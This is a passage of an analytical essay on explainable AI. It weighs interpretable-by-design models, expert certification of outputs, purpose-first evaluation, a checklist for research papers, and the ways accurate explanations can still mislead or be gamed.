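| Use models that people can understand by design | A separate explanation is true of the model | A simple model can be accurate enough, and people will use it well |
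| Verify outputs instead of explaining them | Explanations help people to rely on AI correctly | Experts can check the outputs, and good results will continue in new conditions |
| State the purpose of an explanation first | One score can show that an explanation is good | Each purpose has a suitable test |
| Apply a checklist to research papers | A method works unless someone shows otherwise | Tests that pass review remain valid afterwards |
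| Make developers disclose the risks of explanations | Giving an explanation is at worst harmless | Developers can identify the risks and will report them |

### Models understandable by design

Rudin recommends replacing black boxes with models that people can read directly. One method, CORELS, searches for short lists of rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

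If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only when the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, it produced three rules for predicting arrest within two years. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin reports that this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using fewer factors also reduces typing mistakes. If staff enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 factors will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

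The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence against complex models than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The result mainly shows that courts don't need a secret model. Rudin also has broader evidence, including studies in which interpretable and standard machine learning predicted reoffending about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and improve accuracy significantly.

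Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require organisations to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. Either rule would test the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability case by case.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, acknowledge that language models and many other modern systems have no known interpretable design. Even a readable model needs testing on people, because people who saw a model's full formula for apartment prices corrected its worst mistakes less often than people who didn't see it. Jacovi and Goldberg would also test any claim that a design is interpretable. Such tests matter most for designs more complicated than three rules.

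### Verifying outputs

Afroogh and colleagues propose to stop explaining black boxes to end users. Experts in each field would instead test a system under controlled conditions, certify it, and keep records of how well it performs. The public would rely on those experts, as patients rely on doctors who prescribe paracetamol, which people have used safely for over a century without fully understanding how it works. Developers would continue to study models internally, but wouldn't present the results as reasons for decisions.

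Certifying systems by testing them avoids the premise that users can judge a system by reading about it. It works best when experts can compare outputs with what later happens. Ordinary testing can fail, as it could have with the pneumonia model from Caruana and colleagues that Lipton discussed. The model's predictions matched the records but would have harmed asthma patients in use. A careful trial might catch such a problem, but only if someone thinks to test for it, and looking inside the model can suggest what to test. Certification also creates a new target, because developers could tune systems to the certification test, and the results might then be a poorer guide to everyday performance.

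Afroogh and colleagues admit that experts have biases, that reviews could delay useful systems, and that powerful interests could capture the process. Verification is also not enough for someone who wants to contest a decision. A certificate that a bank's model is right 95% of the time doesn't show whether the bank used the wrong income for a rejected applicant, and US credit law would still require the bank to give its reasons.

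### Starting from a purpose

Freiesleben and König think the most basic mistake is to propose explanations without saying what they are for. One purpose can conflict with another. Telling loan applicants that age made a difference doesn't help them get a loan, since they can't change their age, but they need to know it if they suspect age discrimination.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* argues that researchers should choose a purpose and then test whether their method serves it. They should also state what they are explaining, such as the model's prediction or the real outcome, and which factors they are using to explain it. These requirements would have prevented much of the confusion over importance scores, because a score can describe a model accurately without accurately describing the disease the model predicts.

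Freiesleben and König go too far when they say that every explanation method correctly describes some aspect of the model and so can't be wrong. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, note that two runs of approximate SHAP on the same model and data can identify different features as important. If both runs estimate the same quantity, at least one estimate is inaccurate.

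The claim that an explanation's purpose determines the right way to evaluate it is also optimistic. If the purpose is to help people make better decisions, even a false explanation can pass the evaluation. Researchers would still have to say whether the purpose requires faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that faithfulness may not be necessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on one output.

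### A checklist for papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues turn similar advice into five questions for authors and reviewers:

- Does the paper define precisely what it wants to explain, and for whom?
- Could an experiment refute its claims?
- Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits its stated goal?
- Does it describe a concrete use?
- Has the team tested the method with people in that setting, or with a substitute that researchers have validated for the task?

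They say earlier work has met each requirement separately, though perhaps no single paper has met them all. The last question matters most for proxy scores. It treats the value of a property such as stability or brevity as a hypothesis, which researchers must confirm by showing that the property helps people do a particular task better.

One objection is that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear sign of progress in its models' improving predictions, while explainable AI has nothing comparable. That is a good answer, but a checklist can't provide such a sign by itself. More than half of recent conference papers already claim to test faithfulness, so authors could tick that box without changing anything. A validated substitute could also lose its value once researchers compete on it, and the checklist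 doesn't require them to validate it again.

### Cautions about accurate explanations

Martens and colleagues list seven ways explanations go wrong. They may be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent or unnecessary, and they may reveal private information or present evidence selectively. Several of these faults can occur even when everything in the explanation is true. Suppose a bank's model would approve a woman's loan if she earned more, had held her job longer and asked for less money, but would also approve it if she were a man. The bank could tell her only about the income, job and loan amount, which would be a readable explanation and faithful to the model but would conceal discrimination.

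Accurate explanations can also help people evade a system. Martens and colleagues describe a card company that explains why it flagged a payment, such as an amount of exactly $500, and so teaches fraudsters to avoid round numbers. Rudin argues that if people can game a transparent system, its designers probably built it badly, because whatever improves a credit score should also make someone more creditworthy. This is a sensible goal for credit but much harder to achieve for fraud, because a fraudster can stop using round numbers without becoming honest. Round amounts then stop being a useful sign of fraud, as Goodhart's law predicts.

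Martens and colleagues support legal proposals to make developers tell regulators about such risks in advance, so that users do not have to discover them alone. They also define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, and want researchers to develop objective measures of that fit. If developers optimised such a measure without also testing faithfulness, they could end up rewarding explanations for agreeing with what people already believe. Martens and colleagues leave it to future studies to determine how often any of the seven problems occurs and how much harm it does.
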